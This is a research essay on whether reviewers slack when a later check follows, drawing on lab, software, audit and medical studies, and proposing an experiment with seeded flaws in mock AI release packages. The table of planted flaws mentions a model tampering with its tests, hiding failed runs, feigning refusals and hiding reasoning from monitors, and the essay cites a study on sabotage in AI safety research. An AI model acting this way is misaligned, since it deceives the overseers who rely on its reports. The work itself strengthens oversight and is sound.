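Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully verified 112 on average (78%), while people with a partner verified 85 (59%). The gap widened over the 48 minutes, as people with a partner checked slightly less and people alone slightly more. Together, the two members of a pair verified 125 different diagnoses on average, which was not significantly more than one person verified alone. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. But by the arithmetic for two equal reviewers, a pair whose members each verify 53% does no better than one person at 78%, so these pairs, at 59%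 each, had lost much of the benefit of a second person.

The automatic system in that experiment never failed, so Cymek and colleagues could measure only how often people checked, not what they missed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, which Cymek published in 2018, reports an experiment in which the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together found no more than one person working alone. In the group that expected individual feedback, the loafing disappeared and teams did better than individuals.

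Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel found much the same in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013). People with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a surprising failure, but expecting individual feedback reduced the effect. In a related experiment by Marold, which Bertović summarises, people who heard that their partner might be loafing worked harder to compensate.

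These results are weak evidence about later checks, so they don't support a strong warning about staged review. The monitors were evaluated only as a team and were busy with other jobs, but neither fact explains why they differed from the first checkers. First checkers in Cymek's blinded mammogram experiment were also evaluated only as a team, and they did not loaf. Nor did the first checkers in Cymek and Manzey's chemical plant experiment, who were also busy with other jobs.

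Timing is a more plausible explanation. Two monitors watch the same diagnosis during the same few seconds, so one who skips it can assume that the other is dealing with it. Skipping it also leaves nothing for the partner to look at. A first checker, by contrast, works through the material alone and produces a finished set of findings. In a non-blinded sequence, the next checker can see what is missing from those findings. Even in a blinded sequence, the first checker has a job with a beginning and an end, and may do it just as they would if no one else were checking.

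The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Cymek and colleagues point out that one diligent person can usually verify an automatic system completely, so a second is unnecessary. In the mammogram search, by contrast, people working alone missed about 60% of the targets and had good reason to think that their own contribution would help. Release review seems more like the mammogram search in this respect, because METR suspected that it had not found every problem.

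The monitoring experiments may be a better guide when a later check makes the earlier one look unnecessary. Suppose part of a safety review is to confirm that a long list of tests ran to completion, and the next team will confirm the same list. A reviewer might well skip this task because one careful person can do it perfectly, it is dull, and there is always something more urgent to do. The evidence on first checkers is less reassuring about this sort of work than about an open-ended search for flaws.

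Some other experiments on pairs don't test expectations. In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues had 48 students proofread individually or in pairs to find out why working together helps people detect errors. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This is some evidence for keeping reviewers apart, but everyone had a partner, so the experiment can't show whether having one made people more or less careful.

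In the train experiment, McMullan and colleagues found that people were more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. This matters when choosing which flaws to plant in a release package. Noticing that a poll result in a report disagrees with an appendix is a matching task, whereas deciding whether a set of experiments supports the claim built on it requires analysis. An experiment that planted only mismatched numbers could produce the same ceiling effect as Bertović's study, and would provide little evidence about the harder part of a reviewer's job.

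### Second checkers who see good work

People who check second and can see a partner's findings sometimes check less carefully. In Cymek and Manzey's non-blinded experiment, the second checkers received verdicts from a partner who was almost always right. They verified fewer chemicals as time went on and missed more of the defects that the partner had overlooked. They didn't use the time they saved to do better at the task that was theirs alone.

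The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other worked with a robot arm that had supposedly inspected the boards first and marked the defects. The robot missed five of the 96 defects, all in the last quarter of the session. Students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone.

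Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards without rushing, but the students with the robot seem to have paid less attention. An experimenter who recorded only hours worked and areas covered would have judged them just as diligent. Release reviewers might likewise open every document and spend the expected number of days on a package without thinking very hard about it. Time logs are worth collecting, but they can't replace a count of the flaws that reviewers catch.

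In Cymek's mammogram experiment, the second checkers also saw marks from a scripted partner. The marks were correct for three blocks and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked in the last block. The second checkers found 3.05 of them, compared with 3.21 for people working alone, so there was no clear loss. They searched for less time than the first checkers and raised fewer false alarms than either other group. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in the chemical plant task may have made second checkers more inclined to rely on their partner.

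Bertović tried to make second checkers loaf by telling them about their partner. In her second experiment, 55 people checked a colleague's report on the ultrasound images. About half heard that the colleague had long experience in ultrasonic testing, and the rest heard nothing about the colleague. The report contained 13 planted errors: three missing indications, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms.

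The description made no detectable difference. Participants in both groups improved on the report they received, and only five rated the supposed colleague's performance above their own. They could see evidence that the colleague was unreliable, and this apparently influenced them more than the instructions did.

This complicates the results for first checkers. A second checker can judge the partner's skill from the partner's work, but a first checker has to rely on what somebody says, and Cymek and Bertović told their first checkers very little about who would follow. An internal reviewer at an AI company may know far more. After several releases with the same outside auditor, the reviewer will have read the auditor's reports and seen which mistakes it caught and missed. A reviewer who has watched an auditor catch everything for two years might relax in a way that a stranger in a one-hour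 experiment would not. The reviewer might also have come to dread the auditor's reports, and so check more carefully.

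## Evidence from professionals in software, auditing and medicine

Software developers, auditors, nurses and radiologists often check work that a colleague will check again. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, they have careers at stake and know the colleague. Auditing is the only one of these fields in which researchers have told some people to expect a later check and others not to. The studies in software and medicine varied something related, such as the number of reviewers or whether the second reviewer could see the first one's verdict.

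### Code inspections at Lucent

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where a team was writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Whenever a developer finished a unit of code, usually about 300 lines, a researcher drew reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The researchers also randomized the number of reviewers on a team (one, two or four), the number of teams that inspected the code (one or two) and, when there were two teams, whether the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second began. The reviewers read the code separately and then met to agree on a list of defects.

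Porter and colleagues don't say whether first teams knew that a second would follow. Each reviewer's packet held the code, some forms and instructions, and the time and place of the team's own meeting. But the reviewers could easily have found out, because the pool was small, six of its members were building the same compiler, and the researchers had briefed the development team on the experiment.

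In most of the two-team inspections, the 33 without repair, both teams started at the same time. Only nine inspections had one team following another, and the researchers soon dropped that arrangement. It did not uncover more defects, and code authors complained that it doubled their work.

Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Adding a second person who inspected separately also increased the number of defects found, but adding a second team of two to the first did not.

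That last result could be a sign of loafing. Two teams that inspected the same code found almost entirely different defects, so if each had done as well as a team working alone, together they should have found nearly twice as many as one team. But chance could have hidden a real benefit from the second team, because inspections typically found only about 12 defects per thousand lines, or three or four in a 300-line unit, and nobody knew how many defects each unit contained.

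The defects that reviewers found on their own, before the meeting, are better evidence about individual effort. Members of four-person teams found as many of these as members of two-person teams, so having more colleagues apparently didn't make them read less carefully. Porter and colleagues suspect that the larger teams lost their advantage in the meetings, where they rejected more of the issues members had raised, possibly including real defects.

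### Named reviewers and groups at Meta and Mozilla

Engineers at Meta often ask a whole team to review a code change without naming a reviewer. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that each team member was leaving these requests to the others. They ran a trial with 12,500 code authors. For half of them, whenever a change would have gone only to a team, the software also assigned it to one person, picked at random from the three it ranked most suitable. The time changes spent in review fell by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (p = 0.37).

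Time in review includes the hours when a change is waiting for somebody to open it, so a faster review isn't necessarily a more diligent one. If a change waits 10 hours and a reviewer then reads it for 20 minutes, cutting the wait by 72 minutes reduces time in review by 11.6% without changing the reading.

Reading time is a closer measure of diligence, but a reviewer can look at a page without thinking about it. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot seem to have looked at the boards in this way. Rigby and colleagues did not measure how many defects reviewers missed, so we can't tell from the trial whether the named reviewers were more careful.

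The trial didn't vary whether reviewers knew about a later check either. A change needed only one acceptance to go forward, and further testing followed in both groups. The result suggests that people are slow to start a job when anyone on the team could do it. That delay is less of a risk in release review if a particular team is responsible for the review and has a deadline.

*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) measured missed defects by recording which of 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser later caused a regression, meaning that they broke something that used to work. Reviewers accepted changes about equally fast whether the request went to a group or to a named person. But the odds of a regression were 30% lower for group requests, after adjusting for the size of the change, the author's experience and other factors. For a change with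 the study's average risk of 25.6%, that would mean a risk of about 19%.

The apparent advantage of group requests doesn't necessarily contradict social loafing, because most changes had only one reviewer, with an average of 1.16 completed reviews under both kinds of request. The group shared the decision about who would review, and one person then usually did the review alone. Kucera and colleagues suggest that people who choose a review for themselves may be better suited to it than the person the author would have picked. The study was also observational, so the teams that prefer group requests may have had fewer regressions anyway.

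Like the Meta trial, the Mozilla study didn't vary whether reviewers expected a later check. But Kucera and colleagues also consulted nine senior developers, who said that reviewers are stricter with code from outside contributors than with code from staff, partly because staff will be there to fix a regression quickly. If that's true, reviewers relax when they expect somebody to repair a mistake later. This evidence is only anecdotal, though. The developers were trying to explain why staff code causes more regressions, and they also mentioned that staff do harder work and have tighter deadlines.

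### Auditors who expect a review

An auditor examines a company's accounts and records the evidence in workpapers, which a more senior auditor then reviews. The first auditor is in much the same position as an internal team whose review of an AI model will go to somebody else.

Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004), in *Electronic versus face-to-face review*, varied whether auditors expected to discuss their work with a reviewer in person, to have it reviewed electronically, or to have no review. The auditors who expected a meeting felt more accountable and made better judgments. They were also less likely to be influenced by the previous year's workpapers, but they worked less efficiently. Those who expected an electronic review generally did no better than those who expected none.

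One possible reason is that an auditor has to answer questions on the spot in a meeting but has time to prepare an answer to an electronic comment. An internal reviewer at an AI company who expects to send a file to an outside auditor may feel no more accountable than someone whose work nobody will check.

*The Impact of Audit Review and Related Accountability on Auditor Performance* (Hegazy and Kamareldawla, 2024) summarises several other experiments of this kind. Asare and colleagues (2000) found that auditors who expected a superior to review their work tested the accounts more extensively and performed better. In an experiment by Payne and colleagues (2010), auditors who expected an interactive review examined the evidence more thoroughly and were better at spotting a warning sign of fraud, a task fairly similar to finding a seeded flaw.

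Extra effort doesn't always improve the result. Glover (1997) found that accountable auditors wrote more notes but were no better at keeping irrelevant information from diluting their judgment. Auditors who expect a review may also become more cautious without checking more carefully. Lord (1992) found that auditors who had to answer to a partner whose views they didn't know were more likely to issue a qualified opinion, which expresses reservations about the accounts.

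Hegazy and Kamareldawla's own experiment found no significant effect. They recruited 50 senior auditors in Egypt and told 24 of them that partners would review and evaluate their judgments and might ask them to explain those judgments. These auditors wrote their names on their booklets, while the other 26 answered anonymously. Both groups rated the risk from five weaknesses in a real client's internal controls and from eight misstatements in its accounts. They also chose which type of audit report to issue.

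The first group rated their feeling of responsibility at 7.2 out of 10 and the second at 3.4, so the instructions worked. But the groups did not differ significantly in any of their other ratings or in their choice of report. The accountable auditors' answers were somewhat closer to an expert's on the control weaknesses, though not on the misstatements.

Hegazy and Kamareldawla suggest that weak enforcement in Egypt may be the reason. A simpler possibility is that the experiment was too small. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate one. Another is that the auditors received a list of the problems, so those who worked harder might have thought more about each problem but couldn't have found more.

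Who does the next review also seems to matter. Hoos and colleagues (2019), whose study Hegazy and Kamareldawla also summarise, looked at joint audits, in which two firms audit the same company together. Auditors were more sceptical of the company's claim that it could stay in business when they expected a review by a partner in their own firm than when they expected one by a partner in the other firm or none at all. A partner in the same firm presumably has more influence over an auditor's career. By the same logic, an internal AI reviewer might worry more about a review by their own manager than about one by an outside auditor, even if the outside auditor is better at finding flaws.

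A later reviewer may also fail to make up for weak work by the first. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel, in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, found that auditors documented their work less well when the review was electronic. The reviewers did not recognise or compensate for this, and their own judgments were worse as a result. So the usual assumption that the second reviewer's catch rate stays the same when the first reviewer's falls may be too optimistic, at least if the second relies on the first's notes.

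There is one hint that auditors relax before someone takes over from them. US rules require the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another after five years. An experiment by Amanda Winn, described in *Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections, study finds* (Niccum, 2021), found that experienced auditors can reduce their effort before a rotation. The new partner will look at the same client afresh, which is a sort of later check. But the old partner also has less reason to work at understanding a client they are about to leave, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test whether expecting a later check reduces effort.

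### Why the audit experiments may favour a later check

Most of these experiments found that expecting a review helps, or at least does no harm. They don't settle the question for release reviewers, because the comparison groups were different from a reviewer who does the final check. Brazel and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly compared auditors who expected a review with auditors who expected to remain anonymous. In the basic experiment on release review, reviewers in both groups would sign their work, and those without a later check would believe that the public depended on them.

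This matters because, in the model of the reviewer's stake, a later check that catches a miss with probability q changes the stake by q(R − L). Here L is how bad it is for the reviewer personally when a flaw escapes every stage, and R is how bad it is when a later stage catches the flaw. For an anonymous auditor working on an experimental case, L is close to zero, because no real investor will lose money and nobody will know who made the mistake. If being caught by a later reviewer would embarrass the auditor at all, the later check therefore raises the stake.

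Suppose R is 20 and the later stage catches 70% of misses. If L is zero, expecting a later check raises the stake from 0 to 14. If L is 100, as it might be for a named person who signs off on a model's release, the same check lowers the stake from 100 to 44. The results of the audit experiments could therefore be correct for auditors but wrong for release reviewers.

These studies are good evidence that R can be large enough to change how professionals work, especially when they have to face the reviewer, but they can't show whether R is larger than L.

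### Double-checking drugs on hospital wards

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it to a patient. A systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies that compared the two did not define independent checking or examine whether nurses checked independently.

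*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29%. The study's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. If a second nurse had independently caught 70% of the errors that got past a single check, the rate would have fallen to about 0.9 per 1,000.

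Loafing is one possible reason for the shortfall, and critics of double-checking worry that it diffuses responsibility. But the second nurse may have copied the first, or the two may have missed the same errors. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the first nurse knew about the second check whenever there was one.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, found that nurses follow double-checking procedures inconsistently, partly because of interruptions and heavy workloads, and partly because they see little risk or need. Some checks are fully independent, but in others the first nurse primes the second with the expected answer. A signature in the record therefore doesn't prove that two people each did the check.

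Two nurses who check the same dose together are more like the laboratory volunteers who monitored a system side by side than like reviewers who work in sequence. Those volunteers made less effort when they shared the task, and the disappointing results on wards are at least consistent with nurses doing the same.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast-screening programmes in Europe commonly have two people read each mammogram, one after the other. The outcome can be measured because some of the missed cancers appear later. Studies have compared programmes in which the second reader could see the first reader's decision with programmes in which the second reader couldn't, but every first reader in these studies knew that a second would follow.

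In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues followed 87,487 screens in the Netherlands. The programme alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading, and referred a woman for further tests if either reader was suspicious. Blinded reading caught 83% of cancers and non-blinded reading caught 76% (p = 0.01). The share of cancers that both readers missed was therefore about two fifths higher without blinding (24% compared with 17%). Blinding also raised the share of healthy women referred from 2.2% to 2.6%. In *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues found that biopsies were also more common with blinded reading.

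Under the Dutch referral rule, a woman flagged by the first reader would be referred whether or not the second reader agreed. The second reader could add to the referrals only by flagging a woman whom the first had cleared. The most likely explanation for the lower catch rate in the non-blinded months is that second readers did this less often when they could see that the first reader had found nothing.

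In England, by contrast, second readers seem to have been influenced by a colleague's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision to clear her. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women from 43 screening centres. They estimated that, among women at their first screen, second readers recalled 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled if they could see that decision, and 69.8% if they could not. Second readers recalled 2.3% of the women the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see the decision.

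The difference may come from how the programmes handled disagreement. In England, a third reader or a panel settled it, so a second reader could question the first reader's decision to clear a woman without sending her straight for tests. In the Dutch programme, the second reader's suspicion alone was enough to refer her. The Dutch comparison is the fairer test of blinding because the programme alternated methods monthly, whereas most English centres kept to one method and may have differed in other ways.

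Cooper and colleagues also report results for first readers, which are more relevant here. First readers chose whether to hide their decision from the second reader. The second reader could change this setting, but first readers usually had a good idea of whether their decision would be seen. They recalled 5.35% of women when the decision was visible and 5.09% when it was hidden. They detected cancer in 0.78% of women when the decision was visible and 0.80% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

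First readers whose verdicts were visible didn't find more cancers, which suggests that the visibility didn't make them much more diligent. Their extra recalls could be defensive, but Cooper and colleagues take them as a sign that the centres differed, which is at least as plausible.

A second reader is still useful. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) found that the first reader's recalls in a Dutch programme with blinded reading led to 616 cancers being found. The second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found by about 13%. The study had no group of readers who believed that they were working alone, so it can't show whether the first readers would have caught some of those 82 cancers themselves.

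### How the professionals compare with the laboratory volunteers

The audit experiments may explain why Bertović found no clear difference when trainees expected a second inspection. Like the auditors who expected an electronic review, the trainees had little or no contact with the person who would check their work. Reviewers' effort may depend less on whether a later check exists than on whether they will have to answer for what it finds.

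Cymek's mammogram experiments fit this explanation less well. First checkers outperformed people working alone by about as much in the blinded version as in the non-blinded one, and accountability to the partner can't explain the blinded gain. The English first readers, who did the real job that Cymek simulated, also found about as many cancers whether or not the second reader could see their decisions. In both cases, visibility seems to have mattered less than it did for the auditors. Perhaps people searching an image already try hard to find everything, while auditors have more freedom to decide how much evidence is enough. Release reviewers both search for problems and decide how much evidence is enough.

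The audit experiments also suggest that it matters who the next checker is, a factor the laboratory experiments on first checkers mostly left out. If release reviewers respond as the auditors did, they could behave differently when told only that "another team" will follow than when told which team it is and that it will meet them to discuss its findings.

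## Building the experiment for AI release review

An AI company or an outside institute could run the experiment by giving reviewers shadow packages, which are realistic release packages made only for the experiment. No decision about a real model would depend on these reviews, and the organisers would know how many flaws there were to find because they had planted them.

The basic experiment compares reviewers who expect a later check with reviewers who don't. Evidence from laboratories and workplaces suggests adding a third group, because expecting a later check can make reviewers feel both less needed and more accountable, and with only two groups these effects could cancel out.

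### Three conditions

The organisers assign each review at random to one of three conditions:

| | A: final verdict | B: blinded later review | C: later review with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the package next | Nobody | A second team | A second team |
| What the second team sees | – | The package only | The package and the first reviewer's findings |
| Who learns what the first reviewer missed | Nobody | Nobody | The reviewer and the person who commissioned the review |

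Everything else stays the same. Reviewers get the same fee and deadline and sign their reports in every condition. The researchers who count the misses see code numbers instead of names. The organisers describe the second team in the same words in B and C, because reviewers will react to how good they think that team is.

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of being dispensable. In both conditions, nobody will connect a miss to the reviewer who made it, but in B somebody else may still catch the flaw. If reviewers look less carefully in B, they are loafing because their work seems to matter less.

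Comparing B with C isolates the effect of having to answer for misses. A second team follows in both conditions, but only in C will anyone tell the first reviewer, and the person who commissioned the work, what that reviewer overlooked. (In the model of the reviewer's stake, B sets R close to zero and C raises it.)

Condition C changes two things at once, since the second team both sees the findings and reports back the misses. If C did better than B, we wouldn't know which change was responsible. A fourth condition, in which the second team sees the findings but reports nothing back, would separate the two effects, though it would require a third more reviews. The combination is worth trying first, because making the findings visible seemed to do little on its own for the English mammogram readers.

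A company would care most about comparing A with C, because this shows whether an accountable first reviewer does better or worse than one who has the last word. Suppose the catch rates were 60% in A, 50% in B and 65% in C. The company should then keep its later check and make sure first reviewers are told what they missed. If the rates were instead 60%, 50% and 50%, feedback would not have helped, and the company would need another way to keep first reviewers working hard.

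Missing a flaw in a shadow package won't harm the public, so the organisers have to attach some other consequence to the final verdict. They could set aside money for a charity, then deduct some for every seeded flaw that gets through all the stages and a little for every false alarm. In A, the deductions depend on the reviewer's own report, while in B and C the second team can still prevent them. The organisers should announce only the total for the whole experiment, because reviewers in A could use a figure for each package to work out how well they had done.

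### How to avoid lying to reviewers

Cymek told participants that they had a partner when they did not. Such deception would be a poor model for this experiment. Few people are qualified to review AI models, and many of them know one another, so they would soon learn of the trick, and reviewers in the next study would doubt whatever the organisers told them. Bardsley (2025) explains in *Control Without Deception* that experimental economists avoid lying to participants for a similar reason, since it may spoil the participant pool for later experiments.

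The simplest solution is to make the instructions true. A computer assigns each review to A, B or C, and a second team then reviews the packages in B and C. Reviewing two thirds of the packages twice is expensive, but the second reviews also show how much the whole sequence catches and whether the two stages miss the same flaws.

Alternatively, the organisers can hold a lottery and disclose the odds. They tell some reviewers that the package has a 90% chance of going to a second team, and others that it has a 10% chance. The computer makes the draw after the reviewer submits the report, and the organisers publish all the draws so people can see the odds were real. The two sets of instructions differ by a single number, whereas separate instructions for A and B might differ in other wording that affects how people work.

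With odds of 90% for one group and 10% for the other, the lottery saves no money over checking every review in one group and none in the other. If each group has 100 reviews, about 100 go to a second team either way. The lottery also makes the effect harder to detect. If reviewers respond in proportion to the odds, the difference between the groups will be only 80% as large as the difference between a certain later check and none. They may not respond in proportion, since some people will treat a 10% chance as zero. A third group with a 50% chance would help show whether the response is proportional.

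In Bardsley's Conditional Information Lottery, participants instead face several scenarios. They know that some are fictitious but can't tell which, so each one might be true. For release review, a reviewer could get three packages, each with a label stating what will happen if the computer picks that package. One label might promise a second review with feedback, and another no later review. At the end, the computer picks one package and the organisers do what its label promised.

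This would cut the share of reviews that need a second review from two thirds to two ninths. But each review would then have only a one in three chance of counting and would be just as tedious, so busy people might put less effort into all three. A real sequence is better if the organisers can afford the second team.

### What the BMJ trial found

*The BMJ*, a medical journal, once sent its own reviewers papers with planted errors to test whether training improved their reviews. The training helped only slightly. The trial is more useful here for showing what happens when professionals review material with planted flaws.

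For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published papers and put nine major and five minor errors in each. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) suspected that some reviewers missed flaws because they stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. A reviewer who lists three fatal flaws and recommends rejection has done a sensible job, but scores only three out of nine. In a release review, the organisers should therefore ask for every flaw the reviewer can find, as well as a verdict, and shouldn't plant so many flaws that the package is obviously hopeless.

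Some of the reviewers searched the literature and found that their paper was based on a published one. Some of them assumed that it must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted it and looked harder. A shadow package adapted from a public document, such as Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, would have the same problem, because anyone could compare the two versions. The organisers should invent a model and its results, or use an internal package that no participant has seen.

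### Planting the flaws

The flaws should resemble mistakes that could occur in a real package. These four would do, and they call for different kinds of work:

| Flaw | What the safety report claims | What the evidence shows | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated test set | The model refused 475 of 500 harmful requests that it had never seen in training, which meets the company's 95% threshold | 200 of the requests were in the training data, and the model refused all of those; it refused only 275 of the other 300 (92%) | Compare the list of test requests with the list of training data |
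| Omitted failed runs | The model never tampered with its tests in 40 runs | The run numbers in the log go up to 46, and the model tampered in the six missing runs | Check the log against the report |
| Mis-scored transcripts | An automatic grader counted 200 transcripts as refusals | In five of them, the model refuses politely and then does what the user asked | Read the transcripts |
| Unsupported safety claim | The model is unable to hide its reasoning from a monitor | The test cited showed only that the model didn't hide its reasoning when nobody asked it to | Think about what the test measured |

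The first two are mostly matching tasks. The last requires analysis, at which the people checking trains were less accurate.

Finding the mis-scored transcripts depends most directly on effort. A reviewer who reads 40 of the 200 transcripts, chosen at random, has a 68% chance of opening at least one of the five bad ones, compared with 41% for a reviewer who reads only 20. Finding the unsupported claim depends least on effort. An expert might spot it in a minute and a novice might never see it, so an experiment that used only flaws of that kind would mostly measure skill.

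The best example to follow for the editing is *Tampered ML*, a benchmark for AI systems. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in 1,858 descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers. A language model first planned a flaw in the experiment's method, then made the smallest edit that would introduce it. The typical description was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words. The benchmark tested language models, but the same method would suit an experiment with human reviewers.

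An edit then had to pass several checks, which the organisers of a release-review experiment could adapt:

1. It really departed from what the original researchers had done.
2. It changed the experiment that somebody would run, and not only the wording.
3. A reader could detect the flaw from the text supplied, without looking up the source.
4. No odd phrasing or stray comment gave it away.

The third check matters most in a release package. If the organisers delete six runs and every trace of them, even a perfect reviewer can't detect the flaw, so it can't measure how carefully reviewers work. The organisers need to leave the gap in the run numbers as evidence.

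It is easy to fail the fourth requirement without noticing, because people may learn to recognise edited passages by their style even if they don't understand what is wrong with them. The organisers should make harmless edits in the sound passages too, so that signs of editing don't point to a flaw. Ebadian and colleagues gave the people who checked their flaws a practice item with one such edit, a mention of "established best practices" that made no difference to the method.

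The organisers also have to decide how many flaws to put in each copy. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) made four copies of each of their 30 papers. They left one copy clean and planted four different errors in each of the other three, for a total of 12 errors in nearly every paper. The errors were of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems) at three levels of severity, and each combination appeared once across the three flawed copies.

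A shadow package could use a similar rotation. The organisers choose 12 passages and write a sound and a flawed version of each. They then make three copies of the package, each with four flawed passages and eight sound ones, so that each passage is flawed in only one copy. Four serious flaws may be more than a real package contains. People get worse at finding things that are rare, as Cymek notes of baggage screeners and radiologists, so reviewers may be more alert in the experiment than in their jobs. But with only one flaw per package, the experiment would need far more reviews.

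### Checking that the flaws are real and neither too easy nor too hard

People who plant a flaw tend to think it is obviously a flaw. Ebadian and colleagues had 92 people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 of their items, with one person checking each item. That person first saw the original and altered descriptions, without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one. The researchers then revealed the flaw and asked whether it was real and serious enough to matter.

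They estimated from the answers that 86% of the flaws in the benchmark were valid. When validators judged a flaw invalid, it was usually because the altered method was a reasonable alternative. Only 66% of the items that the three strongest models all failed were valid. So if nobody catches a flaw, it may be very subtle, or it may not be a real flaw.

Invalid flaws would matter more here than in a benchmark with 1,858 items, because three shadow packages with 12 flaws each would have only 36. If 14% of those were invalid, reviewers would lose marks for missing about five flaws that weren't real. At least three independent experts should therefore check each flaw, using the same two steps. The first step is useful because when validators had preferred the original before they knew the answer, they later called the flaw valid 93% of the time and never called it invalid.

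The same experts should search the sound version for flaws the organisers didn't intend. Any long safety report will contain some, and a reviewer who finds one should get credit rather than be marked as raising a false alarm.

The task's difficulty needs a separate test on people like the eventual participants. Bertović's inspectors had too easy a task, with a detection rate of 97%, while the BMJ reviewers had too hard a one. Reviewing AI safety research may be harder still. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws, and catching more flaws meant raising more false alarms.

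The effort model from the theory section suggests a target. There, a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a flaw with probability 1 − exp(−e). Cutting effort by a fifth therefore lowers the catch rate by

exp(−0.8e) − exp(−e).

The cut lowers the catch rate most, by about 8 percentage points, when e is about 1.1, which corresponds to a catch rate of 67%. It lowers the rate by 5 points for flaws that people catch 29% of the time, and by 3 points for flaws they catch 97% of the time. The organisers should therefore look for flaws that half to three quarters of the pilot reviewers catch, and replace those that nearly everyone or hardly anyone finds.

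Building the experiment takes several attempts. For *First Come First Served* (2022), a study of how software developers review code, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues ran four rounds of pilots with 15 people before the main experiment. In that experiment, 49% of the 106 participants found one of the two planted bugs and 47% found the other.

The organisers also need a policy on AI models, which many reviewers will expect to use. The best single model that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, caught 81% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers. A reviewer could paste a package into such a model and score well without reading much of the package. The organisers should give every reviewer the same assistant, record what they ask it, and run it on the package in advance to see which flaws it finds by itself.

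### Rotating packages, flaws and positions

Each reviewer could work in only one condition, or review three packages, one in each condition. The second plan needs fewer people, but expectations from one package may carry over to the next, as they may have done for Bertović's trainees.

If each reviewer works in all three conditions, the organisers should vary the order of the conditions and which package is used in each. Otherwise, a difference between A and B might only be due to one package being harder or reviewers being tired by the third. The organisers should also balance the groups by employer and by experience with release reviews, since a few veterans in one condition could distort the result.

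A flaw's position in the package matters too. Fregnan and colleagues planted their two bugs in the first and last of five files, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. Of the 56 people who had one of the bugs in the first file, 34 (61%) found it, compared with only 18 of the 50 (36%) who had it in the last. Position had no clear effect on whether people found the other bug. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, yet most didn't think that position had made any difference.

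Each flaw should therefore come early in the package for some reviewers and late for others. This guards against bias and gives the experimenter another way to detect loafing. A reviewer who expects a second team may start carefully and stop early. In that case, the gap between A and B should be small for flaws near the beginning and larger for those near the end.

### Checking that reviewers believed the instructions

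An instruction can affect only people who read, understand and believe it. Before they start, reviewers should answer three questions about whether anyone will review the package after them, whether any later reviewers will see their findings, and whether anyone will tell them what they missed. The organisers should correct wrong answers immediately, as Cymek did after a similar questionnaire.

It is harder to check whether reviewers believed what they were told about a second review. The organisers can ask them how likely they thought a second review was, and how likely it was to catch a flaw they had missed. They should ask after the reviewers submit their reports, because asking at the start would draw attention to the purpose of the experiment. If people in A put the chance of a second review at 40%, the instruction didn't work, and we could conclude little from finding no difference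 between A and B.

Reviewers may find condition A hard to believe, because they will know that researchers will score their reports, which is itself a kind of later check. Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers that the papers were part of a study, and thought this could have made them either more or less careful. The organisers can't remove this effect, but they can keep it equal across conditions and tell reviewers that the scoring won't be used to fix any flaw the review stages miss.

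The main analysis should include everyone in the condition to which the computer assigned them, even reviewers who didn't believe the instructions. The conditions may affect who would be excluded, so excluding people could spoil the random assignment. For example, Cymek excluded people who raised false alarms on more than 20% of the images without letters, a rule fixed in advance. In the blinded experiment, this rule removed two people, both first checkers. If expecting a later check makes people mark more doubtful spots, a rule like that removes the people whom the expectation affected most.

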